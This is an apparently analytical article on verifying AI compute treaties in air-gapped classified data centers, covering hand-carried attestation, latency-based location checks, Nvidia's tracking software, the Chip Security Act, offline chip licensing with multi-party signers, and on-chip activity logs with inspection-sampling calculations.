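Every report that matches the hash must have existed on Monday afternoon, so the verifier knows to within a few hours when the chip signed it. If a key leaks on Wednesday, Monday's reports are still usable. This works only if officers will examine two short lines while the courier waits.

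The prover could still change the software on Monday evening and restore the approved version before the next visit. Ten thousand valid reports also can't rule out another thousand chips in the next room that never sent one. To learn what happened between visits, the verifier needs a trustworthy record kept inside the region, either by the chips or by a separate device.

### Why a location check can't wait for the courier

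Location checks began as a way to catch smuggled chips, but a treaty could use them to confirm that chips stay at the sites their owners declared. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the usual method. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a challenge and converts the delay before the chip's answer into a distance. Several servers together can estimate the chip's position. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary prototype already works on H100s, which have the cryptographic identity needed to show which chip is answering.

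The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes a time *t*, the chip is at most

*r* = ½ × *t* × *κ* × *c*

from the server, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second, and *κ* is the fraction of it that signals reach. In optical fiber *κ* is about two thirds, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for 100 kilometers of distance. A cautious verifier would set *κ* to 1, since a cheat might use a radio link, and allow for 150.

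Suppose the landmark server is in northern Virginia and the chip is 100 kilometers away. The signal's round trip through fiber takes one millisecond. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites earlier research that found equipment at the edge of the network adds about five more. The server therefore measures six milliseconds, which places the chip within 600 kilometers. That is imprecise, but it rules out Beijing, about 11,000 kilometers away, because a round trip through fiber would take at least 110 milliseconds. The verifier could subtract the usual five milliseconds to get a tighter limit, but then a cheat with unusually fast equipment could make the chip appear up to 500 kilometers closer than it is.

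*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that the computer hosting the chip can delay an answer but can't make it arrive early, so a fast answer shows that the chip is near the server, while a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. The paper also found that precision depends on how close the landmarks are. It located one type of chip to within 79 kilometers in an area with many landmarks, and another to within 298 kilometers where the nearest usable landmark was farther away.

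With a courier, *t* is at least one week, or 604,800 seconds. The formula then places the chip within 60 billion kilometers of the server, which rules out no location on Earth. A faster courier wouldn't help, because even a one-second delay allows for 100,000 kilometers, more than twice the Earth's circumference. A data diode doesn't help either, because the challenge and the answer have to travel in opposite directions. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions would allow the exchange, but together they form the two-way connection that the air gap is there to prevent.

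A landmark server therefore cannot distinguish a chip in a classified region from a smuggled chip that someone has unplugged, since neither responds. A treaty that relied on these checks would need a list of chips exempt from responding, plus some other way to confirm where those chips are.

### A landmark server inside the fence

The verifier could move the landmark server into the region. Distances there are short, so the measurements would be much more precise than over the internet. If a chip responds within 50 microseconds, it is at most five kilometers of fiber away. Computing a cryptographic signature could take longer than that, and each millisecond of computing would add 100 kilometers to the estimate. The chip would therefore have to return a short value first and sign the exchange afterwards.

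Because response times are measured inside the region, the result can leave slowly. The landmark could sign a statement that all 10,000 registered chips answered within 50 microseconds at noon on Wednesday, and the courier could carry it out the next Monday. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an arrangement that would reveal even less. It uses FlexHEG, a protected processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks or enforces agreed rules. A FlexHEG device could contact the landmark without identifying itself, work out its own location, and state only that it is in an allowed area.

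However, these results only show that the chips are near the landmark. If the owner moved the landmark and the chips together to a secret site, the timings would be the same. The landmark can't use distant servers to prove its position, because it is also behind the air gap. Satellite navigation is a poor substitute, since the signal may not get through the walls and the owner could broadcast a false one. Someone the foreign verifier trusts would have to install the landmark, seal it to the building and come back to check the seal.

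That could still save a lot of work, because an inspector would have to examine one landmark instead of 10,000 chips. If the landmark has a clock and can generate nonces, it can also request attestation reports at random times and store them for the courier. This would be more valuable than measuring distance, because the prover would no longer know when the next check was coming. But the landmark would then be a foreign monitoring device in a classified data center, and the security officers would have to decide whether to allow it.

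Both methods also assume that nobody has extracted the chip's identity key. Anyone who had the key could place another computer beside the landmark to answer in the chip's place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore predicts that better physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than existing hardware allows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that strong FlexHEGs would make location checks unnecessary, because the devices could enforce the rules wherever they were.

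### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has turned delay measurement into a product for connected data centers. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* describes an optional update that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can. Wccftech reports that the update indicates the country where the chip is operating, and that Nvidia confirmed there is no kill switch.

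The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free for three generations of data-center chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program can also use attestation to check that chips are genuine, but only on the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The example region's H100s belong to the older Hopper generation, so the program could not check them this way even with a network connection.

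On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use the tool to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would start or how auditors would verify locations.

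A classified region could hardly accept this software. A summary on daily.dev lists power, temperature and performance among the data the software streams to Nvidia, and these would reveal how the region's workload changes from hour to hour. An operator could save the data to a disk for the courier, but this would make the delay measurement impossible and let the operator edit the other data. The site visits are the only part of Nvidia's program that would work unchanged.

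### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory, but only for exports. The Chip Security Act was stricter when it began in May 2025. Its original text, published by the House China Select Committee, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The semiconductor industry's trade association objected in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later claimed that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could comply, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)).

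A House committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, as The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* records. In June, Republican cosponsor Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the annual defense bill. It gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism has to show reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip, but any of the following could qualify:

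- regular on-site audits or inventories;
- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the department considers reliable;
- location checks with a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that the department finds convincing.

The bill's "attestations" are written assurances from a company and are unrelated to a chip's signature. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. With so few people, the department would presumably leave most of the inspection to companies.

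By November, the Senate's version of the defense bill also contained the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared the Act for the final package. Her unnamed sources said the Act had changed very little. Both chambers still had to pass the package, so the Act was not yet law and its wording could differ from Huizenga's version.

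Huizenga's text would not cover chips in classified regions in the United States. Its rules of construction state that nothing in it directs the department to apply the requirements to chips inside the country, whoever owns them. It therefore needs no exemption for domestic government systems and contains none. Chips that an American company ships to an ally's classified region would be covered, unless the department waived the requirements, which it can do on grounds that include national security. In China, the aim is to find American chips that should not be there, which would not help monitor a Chinese classified region built with Chinese chips. Under an AI treaty between the United States and China, the Act would therefore leave both countries' domestic classified regions unmonitored.

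The requirement offers a precedent for disconnected chips, because an allied government could satisfy it with an audit or a company's statement, without connecting the chips to a network. According to Infobae's report, these alternatives are easier to evade than location signals. They also require the verifier to trust whoever vouches for the chips. The Commerce Department may believe an American company that vouches for chips in an allied country, but China would have little reason to believe the same company about chips in an American intelligence agency's data center.

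The text also doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that may limit what a chip can do, so someone who discovers a diverted chip under the Act can't turn it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license for advanced processors to operate. According to Infobae, each processor would have to verify its license before connecting, which leaves unclear what a chip that never connects would have to do.

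## Licenses carried by hand to disconnected chips

A chip that never connects to a network can still receive a license carried in on a disk. The chip checks the license's signature itself, so the signer doesn't have to trust the courier or anyone else who handles the disk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes this point specifically about air-gapped chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that would let a treaty body or national regulator ration computing by issuing or withholding licenses, and it also allows for delivering them on physical media.

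The method is known as offline licensing. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares it to the product licenses that unlock commercial software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites a hardware precedent in Intel, which already sells licenses that unlock certain functions of its processors. An order to stop would be simpler than a license that needs constant renewal, but the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the order, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains.

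Licenses go into the region, which worries security officers less than information leaving it. If the signer has issued one week's allowance to each of the example region's 10,000 chips, and the owner hasn't defeated the mechanism, the signer knows that none of those chips can have done more than a week's work, even if no report ever comes out. It doesn't know what the work was.

Two designs by the researcher James Petrie differ in whether a chip has to send anything out before it can get a license.

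### Licenses issued in advance

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal licensing scheme that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips it has already sold. Petrie designed it for export controls, with a regulator signing the licenses, but a treaty body could sign them instead. Each license names one chip and contains a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. The design does not distinguish between kinds of work.

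A chip with this firmware goes through four steps:

1. When it starts, it looks in its memory for a license that names it, carries a valid signature, and has a higher number than any license it has used before.
2. If it finds one, it permanently records the number, so that nobody can use the license again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
4. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license. If there isn't one, it refuses to compute.

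Petrie suggests that the owner of air-gapped chips could collect their device IDs and send them to the regulator, most simply by email. Security officers in the example region would first have to release the list, but they could read it, since 10,000 IDs of 16 characters fill about 55 pages. The list reveals how many chips the region has, but it has to leave only once unless the owner adds or replaces chips. After that, the courier brings in about 10 megabytes of licenses every Monday and takes nothing out.

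Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. How long that lasts depends on the chip's clock speed. At an assumed 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, it lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

The region would stop a few hours before each courier visit. The same license would last 7.7 days at 1.5 gigahertz and 5.8 days at 2 gigahertz. A signer who wanted to keep the region running would therefore write a larger number into the license, which would also give officers time to examine the disk.

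The chip's memory sets a tighter limit. The record of used licenses has to survive a restart, and the owner must not be able to change it. Ordinary flash memory doesn't meet the second condition, since an owner could restore an old copy. Petrie proposes using spare fuses, tiny elements that a chip can switch once and never switch back. He guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each license uses up one bit, the chip can accept only so many licenses in its lifetime:

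| Unused fuse bits | Daily licenses last | Weekly licenses last | 13-week licenses last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 days | 50 weeks | 12.5 years |
| 100 | 100 days | 1.9 years | 25 years |
| 300 | 300 days | 5.8 years | 75 years |

These figures assume that the chip never restarts. In this design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license, so every restart uses up another license and another fuse. If a chip has 100 spare bits and its owner wants to use it for five years, it can use one license every 18 days on average, including replacements after restarts. Petrie proposes making each license larger, which helps the owner but makes it harder for a verifier to stop the chips quickly.

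### Saving licenses for later

The region can't wait until Monday for a new license every time a chip restarts, so the signer has to supply spares. The owner can then keep the spares and use them after the signer has stopped issuing licenses, which Petrie calls stockpiling.

An owner can also stockpile licenses by leaving chips switched off. Suppose the signer sends one weekly license per chip for a year, and the owner runs each chip only every other week. At the end of the year, every chip has 26 unused licenses. If the signer then stops sending them, the region can run for another six months and perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The owner gains no computing overall, because it gave up the same amount during the year, but the signer can't stop it during those six months.

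Petrie's remedy is for the regulator to issue a chip more licenses only after receiving signed evidence that it has used its old ones. For the example region, that means 10,000 attestation reports, or about 100 megabytes, on the outgoing disk. The chips don't have to wait for the signer to read these reports, so a delay of a week or two does little harm. But the region loses the main advantage of licenses issued in advance, which is that no data has to leave.

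An expiry date in the license would make the reports unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists one as a possible part of a license. However, an air-gapped chip can't get the date from a time server outside the region, and the owner could set back the clock on a server inside it. The chip would need its own protected clock, with a power source that keeps the clock running when the chip is off.

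### Licenses that answer a fresh nonce

The second design makes stockpiling much harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit controls an essential function, such as addition or data routing, and stops performing it when its own allowance reaches zero, which makes the chip's results faulty. To use the chip without a license, someone would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. Petrie estimates that even 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1 percent of a chip like the H100.

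To get a license, each circuit generates a random 16-byte nonce. The signer returns a license valid only for that nonce, so nobody can obtain it before the nonce exists. The circuit then adds the license's allowance to its meter. The meter starts at zero every time the chip powers on, so an owner cannot save unused allowance by switching chips off.

Only new chips can have these circuits, so the owner of the example region would have to replace its H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to secure on-chip mechanisms adequately, and Ansari's survey allows another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The calculations below assume that each new chip is as fast as an H100 and has 1,000 circuits.

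One renewal then involves 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million circuits. Their 16-byte nonces take up 160 megabytes on the outgoing disk. A common form of digital signature is 64 bytes long, so the returning licenses take up at least 640 megabytes. A courier can easily carry this, and the incoming files have a fixed format that software can check.

The outgoing disk is the problem, and Petrie acknowledges that security staff may worry about secrets leaving on it with the nonces, especially at air-gapped data centers. No officer could review 160 megabytes of nonces, which would fill more than 100,000 pages with random characters if written as readable text.

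The licenses discourage some data smuggling. If an insider replaces a chip's nonces with stolen data, the licenses that come back don't match its nonces and the chip stops. To smuggle out 1.6 megabytes a week, the insider would have to idle 100 chips, which someone would notice. A manufacturer could still secretly design the circuits to produce working nonces that contain encrypted data, so Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips.

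Changing the circuits could make the outgoing message far smaller. A server inside the region could hash the 10 million nonces in pairs down to a single 32-byte value. The signer would sign that value, and each circuit would check that its own nonce was included in it. The courier would then carry one line of text out and one signature back. But every circuit would need extra logic for the hashing, and the signer would no longer see how many chips it was licensing. The signer could set an upper limit by fixing the number of hashing steps, but 24 steps cover up to 16.8 million circuits, which leaves room for 6,700 undeclared chips.

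### What a restart costs

A chip that uses the firmware design loads a spare license after a restart and continues, but a chip with embedded circuits needs a new one. If that chip restarts on a Tuesday, the courier takes its nonces the following Monday and brings its licenses the Monday after that, so the chip is idle for 13 days.

If faults restart each chip at random times, after 90 days of work on average, each restarted chip would wait about ten and a half days for its license. Roughly 1,000 of the 10,000 chips would be waiting at any moment.

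A firmware update that requires a restart is worse, because it stops the whole region. Operators could restart on Sunday evening, so that the nonces leave the next morning, but they would still lose a little over a week, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, for every security fix. Operators who patch infrequently would have another reason to wait. A power failure on a Tuesday would stop all 10,000 chips for almost two weeks, even if the electricity came back within a minute.

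Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. For emergencies, he suggests satellite links or physically carrying storage devices. The example region can't use a satellite link, and it routinely carries in storage devices, which Petrie suggests only as a last resort.

In one of Petrie's variants, a circuit forms its nonce from a fixed ID and a count of the licenses it has used, instead of a random number. Petrie offers this as protection against faulty random number generators, but it would also help with hand-carried licenses, because a signer who knew the IDs could predict every future nonce and send licenses without waiting for a request. The signer could include spares for restarts, but the owner could save them, so stockpiling would become possible again. The variant also needs permanent memory in every circuit, about 2,000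 bits for daily licenses over five years.

With random nonces, the two designs compare as follows for the example region:

| | Firmware, licenses in advance | Embedded circuits, random nonces |
|---|---|---|
| Works on existing H100s | Possibly | No |
| Leaves the region at each renewal | Nothing, or 100 megabytes of reports to prevent stockpiling | 160 megabytes of nonces |
| Enters the region at each renewal | 10 megabytes | 640 megabytes |
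| Wait after a restart | None if a spare is available | 7 to 14 days |
| Running time left when renewals stop | Current license plus all saved ones | Current allowance |
| Lifetime number of licenses | Limited by spare fuses | Unlimited |

The firmware paper also describes a version for chips without secure memory, in which each chip sends a random request when it starts. Sending one request per chip instead of 1,000 shrinks the outgoing file to 160 kilobytes, but the wait after a restart stays the same.

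### A daily license and a weekly courier

A signer with an online connection could renew licenses every day and stop a suspicious training run within 24 hours. Petrie assumes two licenses per circuit per day in one of his estimates. Such short licenses are either pointless or unworkable if a courier delivers them weekly.

In the firmware design, the courier would deliver seven daily licenses per chip every Monday. The owner would already have all seven, so a signer who became suspicious on Tuesday would have no more power to intervene than with a single weekly license. Daily licenses would also use seven times as many fuses. Their only advantage is that a restart would waste at most one day's allowance instead of most of a week's.

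With random nonces and weekly courier visits, chips on daily licenses would run on Monday, stop on Tuesday, and wait for the next courier, so the region would lose six sevenths of its capacity. Each license therefore has to last at least a week, and longer if the chips are to keep running through a missed visit. A first license for 14 days, followed by weekly top-ups of seven days, would keep the meters between seven and 14 days.

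An inward data diode would make daily licenses practical, but only if the signer can issue them in advance. The signer could send 10,000 licenses through the diode each morning, and nothing would have to leave the region. If the owner had no stockpile of licenses, a decision to stop issuing them would take effect the next day. Each chip would need more than 1,800 fuse bits over five years, so daily licenses would probably have to wait for new chips too.

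### A rival's hand on the switch

Suppose the example region belongs to the United States, and every renewal needs a signature from China or from an international body in which China has a vote. China could then stop 10,000 American military chips by doing nothing. It could do this during a crisis and blame a technical fault. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because whoever can switch off the chips gains leverage that many states would find unacceptable.

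The chips could become unusable even if the signer isn't hostile. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would be permanently useless, and he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. The signing office would be an obvious target in a war.

Nvidia opposes any such switch. In August 2025, its chief security officer published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (reported in GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025). The statement argues that a built-in off-switch would help hackers and create a single point of failure, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

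Part of the statement is about secret controls, and a treaty license wouldn't be secret. CNAS likewise argues that licensing doesn't require insecure back doors. But Nvidia also objects to any permanent control that the user can't override, and an off-switch for treaty enforcement has to be such a control. The company has a commercial interest in this position, since customers may avoid chips that someone else can turn off.

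According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip the company had just received permission to sell in China, contained a back door. Nvidia denied that it did. A government that reacts this way to a suspected switch in commercial chips would hardly accept a declared one in its military data centers.

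In the firmware design, the United States might be able to escape a Chinese veto. The chip recognizes the license's signer by a public key stored in its firmware, and the manufacturer signs the firmware. The American government could order an American manufacturer to sign a new version with a different key, or with no license check at all. This would reassure the Pentagon, but China would have no reason to rely on the licenses. With embedded circuits, the key is part of the chip's wiring and nobody can replace it after production. This gives the verifier real control, so the military would have more reason to object.

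### Longer licenses

The most direct way to reassure the owner is to make each license last longer. With 13 weeks of allowance, the region could keep working through many crises, and its government would have time to negotiate or withdraw from the treaty.

The verifier pays for this in lost control. A license doesn't reveal a forbidden training run. It only limits how long the run can continue after the signer learns about it some other way and stops renewing. If the treaty's limit is *L* operations and the region performs *R* operations a week, the chips can reach the limit from a standing start in

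*T* = *L* ÷ *R* weeks.

A license that lasts longer than *T* can't stop a run that begins on the day the license arrives. For a limit of 10²⁵ operations, *T* is about four weeks in the example region. In a region with 93,000 chips it is about three days, so even a weekly license would be too long. A limit of 10²⁶ would allow licenses of about 41 weeks in the example region and four weeks in the larger one. Long licenses therefore suit small regions and high limits, and the large classified regions now under construction would need either frequent deliveries or some other safeguard.

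A long license also protects the owner less than it seems to, because in both designs a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance. With random nonces, an attack on the power supply would make the region depend on the foreign signer again.

With licenses issued in advance, the parties could agree on a reserve. The owner might keep 13 weeks of extra licenses in a sealed container that inspectors check during visits. In an emergency, it could break the seal and keep its chips running. The other side would lose its veto for those weeks, but it would learn from the broken seal that something had changed. If inspectors can't enter the region, the owner could keep the container at another site.

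### Several signers

Sharing the signing power would prevent any state from using it alone. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two thirds. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also considers accepting a license from any one of several governments, or requiring all of them to sign.

These rules have very different effects. If *n* parties can sign and a license needs *k* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 parties have to refuse in order to block it. With five signers:

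| Signatures needed | Parties that can license a region together | Parties needed to block a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If a license needs only one party's signature, the United States can license its own region and the treaty restrains nobody, but requiring all five signatures gives every party a veto. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a unanimous rule, under which the chips for a training run start only after all parties have approved the workload. That may be acceptable for a large civilian project that everyone can discuss beforehand, but an intelligence agency can't explain its work to five governments.

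Requiring three of five signatures prevents either rival from approving or blocking a license alone, but the two sides would then dispute who the other three signatories should be. If two of them are American allies, the United States can always get three signatures, even if China objects. A balanced group would have to include states that both sides trust to sign licenses during a war between them, and neither side has much reason for that trust.

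The courier schedule leaves several days to collect signatures, so distance between the signers isn't a problem, but an unresponsive signer is. Ansari lists unresponsive signers and key management among the open questions about shared control of training runs, and notes that nobody has built a prototype. A missing signature would delay an online data center by hours, but in the example region, a signature that missed the Monday courier would arrive a week late.

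The parties also have to decide how the chips verify the group's signatures. If each chip contains five separate public keys, the membership is fixed when the chip is made. Alternatively, the parties can hold shares of a single private key and produce one ordinary signature together. Each chip then needs only one public key, and the parties can redistribute the shares when a government joins or leaves.

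A national signer would remove the foreign veto, and also the wait for the courier if it had a secure link into the region. But the state would then be licensing itself, and the other side would need some way to check what the signer had approved. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that it's much harder to prove that a signer has not issued a license than to prove that it has, because the license itself is proof that it was issued.

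### Chips that slow down, or only report

An expired license doesn't have to stop a chip completely. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which chips would drop to 1 percent of their performance. The example region of 10,000 chips would then have the computing power of 100. This might keep a few essential services running, but for a military that had planned on all 10,000, it would be little better than a complete shutdown.

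It would be more useful to let approved work continue even if a rival withheld licenses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a baseline of computing that no signer can take away, such as running a particular model that the authorities have approved in advance. The region could then still run its existing models but couldn't train new ones, and training is much closer to what a treaty would be meant to restrict. Neither of Petrie's designs can do this, because their meters don't distinguish between kinds of work, though he suggests licenses for specific models as a future extension. A baseline would also reduce secrecy and flexibility, because the signers would have to approve each classified model and the Pentagon changes its models within months. If the signers approved a dangerous model by mistake, they couldn't withdraw the permission.

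The same work describes binding commitments, which need no foreign signer. An owner would set its chips to follow a rule for a fixed time, such as no training above a certain size for one year, and the chips would prove to the other side that the rule was in place. The owner couldn't cancel the rule early, even in an emergency. Each state would make the commitment on condition that its rival did the same, and both would renew before the year was over, so that a refusal gave the other side some warning. For an air-gapped region, this would replace 52 license deliveries a year with one exchange, but a rival could no longer turn off the chips. The scheme would also require FlexHEG hardware that can recognize a training run and withstand an owner who has a year to tamper with it in private.

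The least threatening option is for the chip to count its work and sign the total without ever halting. Nvidia's tracking requirement for some overseas cloud providers is a step in this direction, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* called the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift. However, TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalize customers who ignore it.

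Reporting without enforcement answers the military objection, since no foreign party can interrupt the region's work. It makes the security officers' task harder, because the verifier no longer learns anything from the licenses it has issued and depends entirely on the information that leaves the region. A government's commanders might therefore prefer reports while its security officers prefer licenses. Reports also leave punishment to the other states, which would act on evidence at least a week old.

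## Activity logs kept on the chip until an inspector reads them

A chip can keep a log of its work in its own memory until an inspector comes to read it, without sending the log anywhere. Shavit's 2023 proposal appears to be the earliest detailed design that uses such logs for air-gapped chips. In his design, chips save hashes of the model weights they hold, the owner keeps a record of every training run, and inspectors later check that each hash they find belongs to a run on record. Shavit presents this as a high-level design with several unsolved problems.

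*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods and concludes that data center inspections probably can't detect unauthorized training unless the chips keep activity logs.

### What the chip writes down

The owner of a large model splits its weights into shards and places one on each chip. Every training step changes the shard, which therefore reflects all the training up to that moment. It contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different training runs will practically never produce the same one. A snapshot works like this:

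1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly freezes the chip. If the owner knew the schedule, it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
2. The chip copies its shard to the server that hosts it, and the owner stores the copy.
3. The firmware hashes the shard and saves the hash where the owner can't change it.
4. The chip resumes its work.

Shavit assumes 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days on average. At that rate, the example region's 10,000 chips would take 1,000 snapshots a day, or about one every 86 seconds. Chips that train a model together have to wait for one another, so if all of them shared one run, each snapshot would halt the whole run. If each pause lasted two seconds, the run would lose a little over 2 percent of its time. Storage would be a bigger burden. If every snapshot filled the chip's 80 gigabytes, the owner would have to store 80 terabytes a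 day, though none of it would have to leave the region.

### Where the hash waits

Shavit describes two places to keep the hashes. If the chip has a network connection, it signs each hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and it can't resume until the server acknowledges receipt. This stops the owner from suppressing a hash, but in the example region, one courier would have to take the message out and the next would bring the reply, as with licenses issued in reply to a fresh nonce. Chips would wait ten and a half days on average after every ten days of work. A training run on all 10,000 chips would stop after about 86 seconds and then wait one to two weeks.

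The alternative is to keep the hashes on the chip in non-volatile memory, which retains its contents without power. Only the firmware can write to this memory. Shavit notes that this approach is useful for secure, air-gapped data centers. A chip would save about 37 hashes a year, or less than 1.2 kilobytes. Nvidia's specifications for one version of the H100 list an 8-megabit memory for startup firmware. A year of hashes would fill about a thousandth of that, although the chip would need a section that its owner can't overwrite.

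If the chip stores hashes, the air gap hardly delays verification. Inspectors might visit any data center, connected or not, once a month, and a hash is just as useful four weeks after the chip saves it. The log also covers the days between courier visits, when an owner could otherwise change the software and then change it back.

The owner could still try to run firmware that never writes a log. Secure boot should block this as long as chipmakers sign only firmware that keeps logs. Shavit adds that an owner might install the correct version just before an inspection, so chips may also have to attest earlier that they have updated. The courier could carry those reports. Shavit acknowledges that it would be harder to rule out a chipmaker secretly giving its own government a way to turn logging off.

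### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run, so they can examine a random sample. The verifier first needs a reliable list of the owner's chips, and Shavit would build one by tracking every chip from the factory onward. The number to inspect in each period is

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)] × (*T*ₘ ÷ *T*),

where *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence:

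*q* = [*H* ÷ (*a* × *T* × *C*)] × [1 − exp(−*f* × *T*ₘ)].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chips to inspect in each period | To be calculated |
| *p* | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| *H* | Size of the run, in operations | 10²⁵ |
| *a* | Operations one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| *T* | Length of the run, in days | 365 |
| *T*ₘ | Length of an inspection period, in days | 30 |
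| *C* | Chips the owner has | 10,000 |
| *f* | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

A run of 10²⁵ operations spread over a year needs *H* ÷ (*a* × *T*) ≈ 317 chips working at full speed, or 3.17 percent of the region. Each participating chip has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one snapshot in 30 days, so the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is *q* ≈ 0.0317 × 0.95 ≈ 0.030. If inspectors examine *n* chips, the chance that none holds evidence is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls to 10 percent when *n* is 75.3, so the verifier needs to inspect 76 chips a year. Shavit's figure of 771 a year, for ten times as many chips and a slightly smaller run, is consistent with this result.

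That comes to 6.2 chips per 30-day period. Rounding up, inspectors would check seven each time, or about 85 a year. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially at a central site, so the example region would take one inspector about a month a year.

An owner can't escape detection by changing the number of chips in the run. Using fewer chips for longer exposes the run to more inspections, and Shavit finds that the chance of detection drops by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for less time leaves the total number of snapshots the same, but more chips hold one, so detection becomes more likely.

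Other assumptions affect the result much more:

| Change from the example | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|
| None | 76 |
| The owner finishes the run in 30 days | 62 |
| The chips run at 40 percent of peak speed | 30 |
| The verifier wants to catch a run that stops at 10²⁵ | 152 |
| Both of the previous two changes | 60 |
| Each chip is three times as fast | 229 |
| The region performs only a tenth of the run | 764 |

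A snapshot from the first 10²⁵ operations doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there and stayed within the limit. Shavit's formula therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2*H*, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations in this case. The figure of 152 comes from halving *H* so that the verifier can also catch a run that stops at 10²⁵. But the example region's chips work at 40 percent of their peak, so a forbidden run would need more of them and be easier to find. With both adjustments, 60 inspections a year are enough.

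Even a successful inspection may happen as late as 30 days after the run has finished, when the owner already has the model. If the verifier wants to intervene earlier, Shavit suggests setting *H* to a fraction of the real limit, which requires more inspections.

### Assumptions that have aged

When Shavit wrote in 2023, frontier training was usually one long run on one large group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could now carry out a large run together. If the example region performed only a tenth of a run, inspectors who looked nowhere else would need to examine 764 chips a year. For colluding owners, Shavit proposes pooling their chips and sampling them as if they belonged to one owner. A government could prevent this by keeping its classified regions out of the pool.

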